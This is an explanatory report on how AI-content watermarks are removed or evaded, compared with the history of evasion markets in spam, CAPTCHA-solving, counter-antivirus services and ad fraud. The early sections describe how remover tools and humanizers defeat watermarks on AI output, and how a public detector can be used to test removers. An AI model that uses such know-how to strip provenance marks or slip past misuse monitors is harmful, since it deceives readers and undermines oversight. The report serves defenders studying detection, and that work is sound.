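Researchers have removed embedded watermarks from images, though not in every case. In a research paper by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, a tool called UnMarker reduced the detection rate for the most resistant watermark to 43 percent. If a commercial remover performed the same way, a detector might still recognise many of its customers' images. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* makes the more absolute claim that UnMarker can remove any AI image watermark, even if its user does not know how the watermark works or whether the image has one.

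Google DeepMind reports much better results for its own image watermark. In a 2025 paper, its researchers tested a variant they had made for outside partners. According to Rijo, the detector recognised 99.72 percent of marked images after worst-case transformations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, while the next-best method recognised 83.37 percent. This does not contradict the Waterloo result, because surviving transformations chosen by the developer is easier than surviving an attack designed to remove the mark. Google ran the test itself, and Rijo found no independent verification in the material he examined.

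*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without making the content significantly worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead to almost any other good version.

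The proof depends on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a question has a billion good answers, and the detector flags one in a million of them when they carry no watermark. An attacker who keeps changing a watermarked answer will eventually arrive at something close to a random choice from the billion. The detector will then flag it about one time in a million, because it cannot flag more of these answers without also accusing more people who wrote them honestly. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

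Both assumptions are plausible for an ordinary essay, since software can already suggest a change and judge whether it reads well. They are less plausible for specialised work, where small mistakes are hard to notice, and for content with so few good versions that repeated changes soon produce a bad one. The theorem also does not show that any product on sale removes a watermark. A product may change the text far too little to remove it, and the buyer may not notice.

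Removal can leave evidence. An expert on AI labelling told Southern Metropolis Daily that China's mandatory standard reserves metadata fields for security protection. If companies use them, a check can show that somebody has forged the label, even if the original information is gone. For text, the rewriting itself may be recognisable. Masrour and colleagues found that a detector trained on humanized essays caught nearly all of them by style alone.

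A remover that uses AI to rewrite text may add a new watermark. Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told Business Insider that the provider of such a tool may have to mark its output under EU law. If the tool used a recent Claude model to rewrite the text, the result would carry Claude's watermark again.

### Should detectors be public?

A public detector lets a newspaper reader check a suspicious picture, but also lets someone who has used a remover see whether the remover worked. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University told Business Insider that once a detection tool is public, anyone can use it to build removers.

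Google accepted this risk for images, video and audio. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that SynthID Detector was available to everyone, after more than a year of limited testing. Users sign in and upload a file to check whether it contains a SynthID watermark. The site detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, expects it to support Apple's soon.

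The site has some protection against people using it to develop removers. Google limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. For an image, the site reports only whether it found a watermark, which helps a developer less than a score that fell slightly with each successful change would. The site reveals more for video and audio, where it shows which segments carry the watermark.

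These limits affect developers much more than their customers, because a developer improving a remover might want to test thousands of altered images, while a customer who wants to post one image needs only one check. Customers also had this kind of access to scores before October, since people had used the verification feature in Google's Gemini app 50 million times by May.

Keeping a watermark detector secret also has a drawback, because it protects the sellers of useless removers. A public detector would expose them and drive customers towards removers that work. Whether that would lead to more undetected AI content depends on how many people had been relying on a remover that did nothing.

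Removers make a clean result from a public detector less informative. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, that 200 of these come from companies that use the watermark, and that the detector recognises 99 percent of intact marks:

| | No removal | Marks removed from half of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures detected | 198 | 99 |
| AI pictures with a clean result | 102 | 201 |
| Real pictures with a clean result | About 700 | About 700 |
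| AI share of clean results | 13% | 22% |

A clean result is still some evidence that a picture is real, since 30 percent of all the pictures were AI-generated. But once removers are common, someone who takes it as proof will be wrong more than one time in five. Ziv (2026) warns of this false confidence in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*. Google tells users on its site that a clean result does not entirely rule out AI.

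Positive results remain much more reliable. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about one of the 700 real pictures. Even after people had removed half of the marks, about 99 percent of the flagged pictures would be AI-generated. In the earlier example, evasion made the essay detector's flags much less reliable. Embedded watermarks mostly avoid this problem because real photographs almost never contain one by accident.

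### Is it enough to catch unaltered content?

AI companies can reply that a watermark is still useful even if it catches only people who make no effort to evade it. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove its text watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that watermarks would not stop people determined to deceive but would work against less persistent producers of low-quality AI content. She and Farid both thought companies should keep using them.

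The case for watermarks also gets stronger as AI content improves, because a watermark does not depend on AI models making recognisable mistakes. *SynthID-Image* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that more realistic output will make it harder to establish by detection alone where content came from.

This is a good defence of watermarks on the millions of pictures that people post without much thought, but a weaker one where a flag is costly. A student who could lose $2,000 has a reason to spend time or money on removal, so the watermark will mostly catch students who did not know about it or did not bother to remove it.

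Anthropic's point about rewriting is also more convincing when a person does the rewriting than when a program does. Replacing every word of Claude's essay removes the watermark in either case. If a student does it by hand, the result is at least partly the student's own writing, although the ideas may still be Claude's, whereas a humanizer's version is still machine-written.

Someone who writes an article in Spanish and openly asks Claude to translate it into English will publish a fully watermarked text. Anthropic says the mark does not identify the user, so Sabrina Ramonov, who built one of the free removers, overstated the problem when she complained that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors". But a university or publisher that treated every mark as misconduct would punish this writer and miss a student who used a humanizer.

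People who want unmarked text may not need a remover. Farid expected somebody to release a video model without OpenAI's safeguards soon, and the same applies to language models. Users who can get good enough writing from a model that adds no watermark have little reason to pay for a remover, which limits what sellers can charge.

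## What did spam and malware filters do to the trade in evading them?

Filters at the large mail providers kept most spam away from readers, but they also made the trade in evasion larger and more specialised. Senders began to rent networks of infected computers and to buy accounts and solved CAPTCHAs from sellers who dealt only in these. Malware authors paid for private tests to check whether antivirus products would flag their files. Some of spammers' heaviest losses came from banks refusing to handle their sales rather than from filters.

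### What a filter costs a sender

A learned spam filter learns the features of spam from messages that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted. If a spammer sends identical text to a million people, a few early reports can be enough to block the rest. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how senders responded by writing software that made every message slightly different and by sending more messages. When mail providers began sharing blacklists of computers that sent spam, senders turned to botnets, networks of infected computers that somebody controls remotely.

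A spammer makes money if the average income from a message exceeds the cost of sending it. Let *a* be the share of messages that reach an inbox, *b* the chance that a delivered message leads to a sale, *m* the profit on a sale and *k* the cost of sending one message. The profit per message is then

*abm* − *k*.

A better filter lowers *a*. As an illustration, suppose that one delivered message in 100,000 leads to a sale, that the spammer earns $50 from it, and that sending costs $4 per million messages:

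| Spam filtered out | Messages sent per sale | Sending cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | $0.40 |
| 90% | 1 million | $4 |
| 99% | 10 million | $40 |
| 99.9% | 100 million | $400 |

Raising a filter's block rate from 99 to 99.9 percent turns a profit of $10 per sale into a loss of $350.

Kanich and colleagues measured sales from spam by infiltrating the Storm botnet. They ran eight infected machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the spam. This let them change the links in some messages to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale and never collected card details.

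Over 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy messages led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Botnet owners charged a little under $80 per million to send spam for others, and a spammer typically had to share the income with the pharmacy. A spammer who hired a botnet would therefore have needed a price about 20 times lower to break even. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, since an extra message cost them almost nothing.

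The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity and that the whole campaign would bring in about $3.5 million if it ran all year. The estimate is very rough because it is based on 28 sales, and they warned others not to apply their rates to other campaigns. Still, it suggests that profits were thin enough for a new defence to hurt the spammers.

The researchers also had Storm send spam to test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, and all three providers filtered it very well. Hotmail refused most of the messages, while Gmail accepted many and put them in the junk folder. Of 40,864 infected computers, 81 percent appeared at some point on the blacklist the researchers followed, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Among those listed later, the median delay was 1.5 hours. Many smaller mail domains, however, seemed to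 have no effective protection.

### The price of a solved CAPTCHA

A spammer whose computers are on a blacklist can send from free accounts at a large mail provider instead. To stop people from opening such accounts in bulk, providers introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read but software usually could not. An industry soon grew up that paid people to solve them.

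Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight CAPTCHA-solving services as customers. They sent each one a CAPTCHA every five minutes, in most cases for about four months. The services charged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. All but one got 86 to 89 percent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve around a million CAPTCHAs a day.

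Software that solved CAPTCHAs also existed, but it was usually a poor investment. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write, while workers charge $0.50 per 1,000 solutions. The program must solve 20 million CAPTCHAs correctly before it becomes cheaper than the workers. At 30 percent accuracy, that takes more than 65 million attempts, and the website can change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time."

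A CAPTCHA-solving service is easier to judge than a humanizer, because the website accepts or rejects each answer within seconds. That probably helped push prices down, since buyers had little reason to pay extra for a promise of quality. Much of the drop came out of workers' pay. Typical pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs in 2007 to $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. When the security company F5 signed up as a worker at the solving service 2Captcha, it earned about $0.40 per 1,000, or $1.92 for a full day.

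Solvers also adapted to new puzzles. In December 2009, Microsoft protected one of its sites with a CAPTCHA that required users to pick out the cats from a set of animal photographs. Five weeks later, one of the eight services began offering solutions at twice its normal price. It got 46.5 percent of the researchers' test puzzles right.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best seen as a small charge on every account. Using Kanich's results, they estimated that one spam message earns about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved, a spammer has to send about 100 messages from a new account to pay for its CAPTCHA. If the mail provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses money, even though the CAPTCHA itself stopped nobody. Other checks can therefore be imperfect, as long as they work quickly.

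Providers later raised the cost of a fake account by asking for a phone number, as Google was doing for some suspicious sign-ups by 2010. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per 1,000, had become hard to find at any price. The trade then moved to phone verification, which SIM farms supply. The 8-cent verifications that Euronews found in 2025 cost 80 times as much as the cheapest solved CAPTCHAs of 2010. At the 2008 income per message, an account would have to send 8,000 messages to cover the 8 cents. The comparison is loose, because the platforms and much of the abuse are different, but the cost of a fake account seems to have risen a great deal without becoming prohibitive.

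### Buying accounts to recognise the sellers

Opening accounts became a job in its own right. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues analyzed more than seven years of data from Freelancer.com, a site for hiring freelancers, and found that account creation was among the largest categories of work that served online abuse.

Twitter traditionally suspended fake accounts only after someone had used them to send spam or attack other users, according to Krebs on Security (2013). A group of researchers, two of them working at Twitter, wanted to catch the accounts sooner. With the company's permission, they bought accounts every two weeks for ten months, starting in June 2012. The RCMP, Canada's national police, reports in its magazine that the researchers bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers, typically for $40 per 1,000.

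Defenders, including universities, rarely know for certain which items are fraudulent. The purchases solved this problem because every account definitely came from a seller, and nobody had used it for spam yet. Researchers could therefore look for what one seller's accounts had in common and then search for other accounts like them.

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) estimates that in the months they were active, these 27 sellers registered 10 to 20 percent of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. The sellers earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from them. SC Magazine reported that Twitter suspended more than 95 percent of the suspect accounts.

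The purchases cost only about $5,000. Pangram Labs used a similar method when it trained a detector on the output of humanizers. In both cases, the defender could become a customer because the evasion service had to sell to strangers. The advantage may be short-lived, because a seller who notices the suspensions can start registering accounts differently. These 27 sellers also supplied only a minority of Twitter's spam accounts.

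### Following the money to a few banks

Spammers could replace most of what defenders took away. Filters and blacklists targeted the message and the computer that sent it, but a sale also needed a web address, a server, a supplier and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find out which of these was hardest to replace.

Researchers collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the websites behind them. They concentrated on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and made more than 100 purchases. A single order could involve half a dozen countries. In one, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra that led to a domain registered in Russia and a website in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten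 days later from India.

For 76 purchases, the researchers learned which bank had received the money. There were only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian company responsible for almost 40 percent of the domains. But a spammer could switch registrars easily, whereas a new bank was hard to find:

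| What a defender takes away | What a replacement costs the spammer |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 in bulk, within minutes |
| Infected computers that relay the website | About $5 to $200 per 1,000 |
| Account for receiving card payments | Days or weeks of checks, setup fees and money held back by the bank |

Few banks knowingly accept businesses like these, because the seller's bank is liable when customers demand refunds. Those that do often withhold 10 percent of the seller's income for 90 to 180 days. A shop with sales of $1 million a month could therefore lose $300,000 to $600,000 if the bank closed its account.

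Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many shops had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks that issue credit cards should refuse certain payments to the few banks serving these shops. A defender could update a list of those banks after a few test purchases, faster than a spammer could open a new account.

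### What happened when payments stopped

Card companies and brand owners began trying something similar. Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in June 2011. Under new agreements, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit product from a website and report the sale to the card company. The card company then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Twenty-five sold medicines and 15 sold counterfeit software. The researchers tried to place 676 orders over two years, 429 of which went through, and compared the results with the dates of about 170 complaints against the programmes' bank accounts.

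The software programmes suffered most. At first, only four banks handled payments for 13 of them. In November 2011, a large software company began a thorough series of complaints. The programmes tried 11 new banks, but a growing number of the researchers' orders failed. McCoy and colleagues describe the outcome as the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by credit card. Action against the pharmacies was less thorough and did less damage, although some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

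This is good evidence that payments were a weak point, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. One of the four software banks was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time. Some shops had also become better at recognising test buyers, so a refused order did not always mean the shop had lost its bank. McCoy and colleagues checked their conclusions against what the programmes told their own spammers, and found reports of the same difficulties. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that later payment cut-offs had a similar effect on services that knock websites offline for a fee.

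Cutting off payments reduces demand for evasion services even if every filter stays the same. A message that gets past a filter earns the spammer nothing if the customer cannot pay, so the spammer has less reason to buy botnet time, accounts or solved CAPTCHAs. In the earlier demand formula, this lowers the gain from evasion and leaves the chance of a flag unchanged.

### Private tests for malware

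Antivirus programs search for known malicious files and for features that such files share. Criminals can buy two kinds of service for evading these programs, both with counterparts in the trade around student essays. Crypting services change a malicious file so that antivirus programs struggle to recognise it, much as a humanizer changes an essay. Counter-antivirus services tell customers whether antivirus programs would flag a file, which is a form of score access.

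Legitimate scanning services share the files people upload with the antivirus industry, so a criminal who tests new malware on one of them gives defenders a copy. Scan4you made its money by removing that risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to share information about them. The sellers of Turnitin reports in Hong Kong similarly promise students that nobody will archive their drafts.

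Scan4you operated from at least 2009 and had thousands of users. One of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another user developed Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. He built Scan4you's tests into the toolkit he supplied to other criminals, so they could check their files without visiting the website.

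Trend Micro had been investigating Scan4You, a counter antivirus service, since 2012 (*Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*). The service went offline in May 2017, after police in Latvia arrested the two main suspects. In 2018 an American court sentenced one of them, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison and put the losses at $20.5 billion.

Other services kept operating, and on 27 May 2025 American authorities, working with Finnish and Dutch police, seized four domains that offered crypting and counter-antivirus tools. Undercover officers had first bought the services to confirm their purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. One of the sites was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting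 sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade and that crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000. The FBI linked one of the sites, Cryptor.biz, to the Ryuk ransomware group and at least 37 other investigations.

If the sites were more than ten years old, they were already running when Scan4you closed, and its customers could use them instead for the next eight years. The two official announcements describe the harm customers did before the closures but give no measure of whether malware became easier to catch afterwards, so it is hard to say how much either operation achieved. Arrests may still deter people from starting such a service, and customers of a new one have to trust an operator they do not know.

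The prices also help explain why demand survived. A $1,000 fee matters little to someone who hopes to rob a national retailer, but a pharmacy spammer who earned $8 per million messages had to be careful about even small expenses.

### How far did the defenders win?

Spam filters gave users of large mail providers most of what they wanted. These providers were already filtering the spam in the 2008 Storm experiment very well, and senders have had to pay more for accounts since then. Spam has not disappeared, because a sender with a botnet can tolerate having nearly every message blocked. Better filtering did not end the evasion trade either. The 2025 prices for fake verifications and crypting suggest that sellers still have plenty of customers.

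Mail providers have four advantages. A large provider sees the same campaign arrive in many accounts, so it can learn from the first messages and block later ones. Users quickly report the spam that gets through. The provider's mistakes usually do little harm, since a person can retrieve a wrongly filtered message from the junk folder, so it can filter more aggressively than a university could. Spammers also need to get a great many messages through before they make any money.

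Malware authors do not always have the last of these problems. One successful break-in at a large company can pay for years of work, so even a very good antivirus product leaves them with a reason to keep trying. Universities and AI laboratories each have some of a mail provider's advantages:

| Advantage | Mail provider | University | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees many attempts at once | Yes | Only through its detection company | Yes, for models on its own servers |
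| Soon learns what it missed | Yes, from users | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Makes cheap mistakes | Usually | No | Yes for a refused request, less so for a closed account |
| Faces evaders who need volume | Yes | No | Only for some kinds of misuse |

A university is in the weakest position. Turnitin sees essays from many institutions, but two humanized essays on different subjects have much less in common than two copies of an advertisement. When the detector misses an essay, the student knows but has no reason to report it. A student also has to get only one essay past the detector at a time. A wrongful flag can lead to a misconduct hearing. But the university knows who its students are, so an expelled student cannot simply enrol again under another name, whereas a spammer can replace a closed account for a few cents.

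An AI laboratory is closer to a mail provider when people use its models through its own servers. It can compare requests from many accounts and close the accounts that belong to the same operation. It can't see any requests when somebody downloads a model and runs it privately. It may also never hear about the abuse it misses, because a scam victim is more likely to complain to a bank or the police than to the company whose model wrote the message.

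The volume a user needs probably matters most. Someone using an AI model to write millions of scam messages has a spammer's costs, so a laboratory that quickly catches most of their accounts can make the business unprofitable. Someone who wants help with a single serious attack is more like a Scan4you customer, and may need only one answer that the monitor fails to flag.

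## What does advertising fraud show about who pays for detection?

A mail provider wants its spam filter to work because its users complain about the spam that gets through. But in online advertising, many of the companies that could catch fraud earn a share of the money advertisers lose to it.

### How a fake view earns money

When somebody opens a web page, an automated auction sells its advertising space before the page finishes loading. The website's owner, or publisher, offers the space through a selling platform, and advertisers bid through buying platforms. Ad networks often act as further middlemen. According to *United States of America against Aleksandr Zhukov* (2018), an indictment for advertising fraud, advertisers commonly pay a lump sum, while publishers earn money for each view or click. Every company in between charges a fee. A fraudster can join this chain as a publisher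 or an ad network and sell ad views generated by machines.

The industry calls such views invalid traffic, meaning activity that should not count towards an ad's audience. The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, divides it into two kinds. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, such as search engine crawlers that identify themselves or requests from data centres known for bots. Sophisticated invalid traffic, such as bots disguised as people, takes more advanced analysis to find. Some invalid traffic is harmless, such as visits from search engines, which have to visit a page to list it.

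Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per 1,000 views, of which the intermediaries keep $4. The advertiser buys a million views, and 100,000 of them come from bots on a fraudster's site:

| | Nobody flags the bots | A filter removes all the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser pays | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Intermediaries keep | $4,000 | $3,600 |
| Honest publishers receive | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Fraudster receives | $600 | $0 |

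The filter saves the advertiser $1,000 and costs the intermediaries $400. The intermediaries come out ahead only if ignoring the bots would have driven away more than 10 percent of their business. Their conflict of interest is weaker if the advertiser has a fixed budget and spends the $1,000 on human views instead, because they then earn their usual share. But an ad network that sold mainly bot views would still lose most of its income.

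### Methbot and 3ve

Between September 2014 and December 2016, other ad networks paid Aleksandr Zhukov's network, Media Methane, to place ads, mostly videos, on websites. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, which he passed off as pages from over 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times. The software imitated people by scrolling, moving a mouse and stopping videos midway. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of large American internet providers, so that the servers looked like home computers.

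Getting past detectors was part of what Zhukov sold. According to the indictment, he found in October 2016 that one American security company did not flag his traffic, and boasted to a programmer that the scheme was "magnificent". Two months later he offered a potential partner "100% USA traffic" that could pass several companies' filters.

White Ops, a security company now called HUMAN, uncovered the scheme while working for clients in the advertising industry. It published its findings on 20 December 2016 and called the scheme Methbot. A jury convicted Zhukov of fraud and money laundering in May 2021, and he received a 10-year sentence that November. Prosecutors said that companies had paid more than $7 million for the fake views and that Zhukov had kept over $4.8 million.

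While assessing Methbot, Google and White Ops noticed a small botnet that later became part of a much larger operation, 3ve. Their report, *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), describes three branches of the operation, some based in data centres and some on infected home computers. Prosecutors charged three men over one branch, which used more than 1.7 million infected computers to load ads in hidden browsers. Businesses paid more than $29 million for these ad views.

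The operators of this branch had a form of score access because their software checked whether security companies had already flagged an infected computer for ad fraud. It vetted more than 9.7 million internet addresses in about four months. According to the indictment, one operator warned others not to send a flagged computer's traffic to selling platforms that relied on the company that had flagged it. A platform that used a different detector might still accept the traffic.

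Google and White Ops expected a blacklist to interrupt 3ve only briefly, because its operators could quickly get new addresses. They therefore formed a working group with other companies and watched 3ve for months, while trying to keep the operators from noticing. In late 2018 the companies and the FBI took down the infrastructure, and requests from the branch covered by the criminal charges fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

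Two of the three men pleaded guilty. The third was still at large in May 2022, when prosecutors announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* that Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds.

### Who supplies the fraudsters?

Fraudsters can buy fake traffic from one another as well as generate it. The indictment alleges that the leader of 3ve's botnet branch had earlier bought Methbot traffic for his own companies and advised Methbot's makers on how to avoid detection. Sophos' *9th Methbot suspect arrested in massive clickfraud ring* describes an affidavit about another suspect, who ran an ad network. He told investigators that the network had earned $10 million to $12 million between 2012 and 2016, and that he bought junk pop-up traffic to resell to buyers who wanted it.

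Home internet addresses are valuable to fraudsters because detectors are more likely to flag traffic from data centres. White Ops estimated that Methbot's addresses alone were worth about $4 million, according to Krebs on Security (2016). One branch of 3ve ran its bots in data centres but sent their traffic through infected home computers. An infected computer can therefore be useful to a fraudster even if it never loads an ad.

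The supply of infected devices is still large. Breached.Company reports that the authorities seized the servers controlling the KimWolf botnet in March 2026, in an operation involving nearly two million devices. The damage described in *USA v Butler Redacted Affidavit of Criminal Complaint* (2026) came from attacks that overloaded companies' networks. The seizure is therefore evidence of how many infected devices criminals can control, but not that ad fraud has fallen.

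### Bots that passed paid checks

Verification companies check whether ads reach people. The best known are HUMAN, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify. Advertisers, publishers and ad platforms pay for these checks. Some happen before a platform bids on an ad space, often within a few milliseconds, and others happen after the ad has appeared.

In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses where ads appear, published a test of these services called *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. It used records from three crawlers that visit websites for harmless reasons such as academic research and security. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years. Since a machine had made every visit, the Adalytics researchers knew that every ad in the records had gone to a bot, just as the researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts knew that those accounts were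 fake. The Adalytics researchers then examined the ads' code to see which companies had handled them.

Ads from thousands of brands had reached the crawlers. US Navy ads reached them even though the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service and the crawlers identified themselves as bots and ran in Google's data centres. An IAS tool for publishers labelled as human 17 percent of visits by bots that declared themselves and 77 percent of visits by bots that did not.

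Suppose bots make up 10 percent of views and a filter never blocks a person. A filter that misses 17 percent of the bots reduces their share of the remaining views to 1.9 percent. One that misses 77 percent reduces it only to 7.9 percent, so an advertiser would be paying for very little protection.

PPC Land reported that Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, compared the task to telling a person from a sock puppet holding a sign that says what it is. A bot expert told the trade publication AdExchanger that the technology had failed, not the way companies applied it. AdExchanger also suggested that some companies might be using outdated lists of data-centre addresses. Neither explanation covers every case, because Adalytics found that some ads still reached bots that IAS had correctly identified.

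DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* called the study inaccurate and misleading. In a point-by-point reply, DoubleVerify distinguished between blocking a bot before the auction and detecting it at any point. If a later check removes an ad shown to a bot from the bill, the advertiser doesn't pay for it. The crawlers' records don't show who paid, so Adalytics relied on log files and invoices from several large advertisers, which suggested that platforms had charged them for ads shown to declared bots.

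DoubleVerify also said that Adalytics was promoting its own services, which lacked industry certification. Adalytics does have a commercial interest, but so does DoubleVerify, and certification has a similar problem. Accounting firms carry out the audits for the Media Rating Council, and the company under review pays them, sometimes more than $1 million. (AI companies that pay their own auditors create the same conflict.)

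The study is good evidence that paid checks let through some bots that should have been easy to catch. It doesn't show what share of all ads goes to bots, or how often the checks miss bots built for fraud. Those bots try harder to hide, but verification companies also have more reason to look for them.

### Does the buyer want an accurate detector?

An advertiser who wants sales should want to know which views are fake. But the person who buys the ads may have an employer who judges them by how many views and clicks they get for the money, and an accurate detector makes those figures look worse. Google and White Ops advise advertisers to be suspicious if a new anti-fraud product lowers the reported fraud rate but the share of views that lead to a click doesn't fall. A buyer whose bonus depends on clicks might be happy with such a product.

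Publishers also buy detection, and they lose income whenever it flags their visitors. A platform may want a detector mainly to reassure its customers. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body, gives an anti-fraud seal to companies that filter all their transactions in line with a recognised standard. A platform can display the seal without knowing how many bots its filter misses.

Detection is a credence good for the advertiser, who cannot easily judge its quality. A report that 1 percent of views were invalid could mean that the traffic was clean or that the detector missed most of the bots. An online shop can at least check whether visitors buy anything. A company that pays for video ads to build brand awareness has no such quick test, and Methbot's operators specialised in video.

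At his trial, Zhukov said he had given the online economy the cheap traffic it wanted (Meaker, 2022, *See No Evil*). The jury convicted him, and he had an obvious reason to blame his customers, but some critics of the industry say something similar. Augustine Fou, a digital marketer quoted in Pixel Envy's *Advertising to Bots*, claims that ad exchanges deliberately ignored the fraud. Shailin Dhar, who has studied verification companies, told AdExchanger that larger networks in the United States also trade in fake traffic.

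These are the opinions of people who know the industry, and they don't establish how common such tolerance is. Google and many other companies worked for months to stop 3ve, which is evidence on the other side. Several media buyers also asked Adalytics to review their records, which suggests they wanted to know where their ads had gone. Buyers of detectors differ in how accurate they want them to be, and whoever bears the loss from fraud does not always choose the detector.

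### Why nobody knows the total

Published estimates of the money lost to ad fraud vary enormously. Krebs on Security cites the trade magazine AdWeek for the 2016 figure, BuzzFeed News gives one for 2018, and Adalytics quotes the forecasts by Juniper Research, a market research firm, and the World Federation of Advertisers:

| Published by | Year | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdWeek | 2016 | $7 billion |
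| BuzzFeed News | 2018 | $19 billion |
| Juniper Research | 2023 (forecast) | $100 billion |
| World Federation of Advertisers | 2025 (forecast) | More than $50 billion |

The forecast for 2023 is about twice the one for 2025, even though online advertising grew over this period. The estimates vary partly because they define fraud differently. An estimate may cover only bots, or it may also include ads that never appeared and ads that people saw on worse websites than the advertiser had paid for.

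A deeper problem is that nobody can count the fraud that detectors miss. Suppose a detector flags 5 million of 100 million views, all correctly. There were about 5.6 million fake views if it catches 90 percent of them, but 50 million, or half the total, if it catches only 10 percent. The detector flags the same number of views in both cases, so anyone estimating total fraud has to guess what share it catches.

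Many of the companies that estimate ad fraud also sell protection against it, and large estimates help them sell it. White Ops said that Methbot was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors later established that advertisers had paid $7 million, which Methbot would have taken in less than three days at the low end of White Ops's estimate.

White Ops had multiplied the number of ads it thought Methbot could show by an average price of $13 per 1,000, which implies at least 200 million ads a day. The indictment gives the operators' own record for one day in October 2016, when they took in about $56,000 from 16 million fake views, or $3.50 per 1,000. White Ops' volume was at least 12 times the recorded volume, and its price was almost four times the recorded price. Intermediaries' fees may account for part of the difference in price. The difference in volume is harder to explain, but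 the bots offered more than 442 million ad spaces for sale that day, and fewer than 4 percent of these offers led to a view. Anyone who judged the scheme by the offers would therefore greatly overestimate its income.

The court figures could be too low. *Eight people charged with running a multimillion-dollar online ad scam* (Robertson, 2018) quotes Tamer Hassan, White Ops' chief technology officer, telling The Verge that prosecutors usually give numbers they are prepared to prove. Even so, the $36 million from both cases, spread over about four years, is less than 0.2 percent of the $19 billion estimated for 2018 alone. Google and White Ops believed that Methbot was probably the largest ad fraud operation known in 2016. Either many other schemes went undiscovered, or the worldwide estimates are much too high.

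### Checking the seller instead of the viewer

Methbot and 3ve both sold ad space on famous websites they had no connection with. The advertising industry responded with ads.txt, which Adobe's *Brand safety and media quality* dates to June 2017. A publisher puts this public file on its website to list the companies allowed to sell its ad space. Before bidding on space that supposedly belongs to a newspaper, a buying platform can check the newspaper's file and refuse the offer if the seller isn't listed.

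Fraudsters can't pass this check by simulating more realistic mouse movements. The buyer no longer has to guess from behaviour whether an offer is genuine, because the publisher has already listed who may sell. An honest seller can still lose business if a publisher forgets to list it, but the publisher can correct the file.

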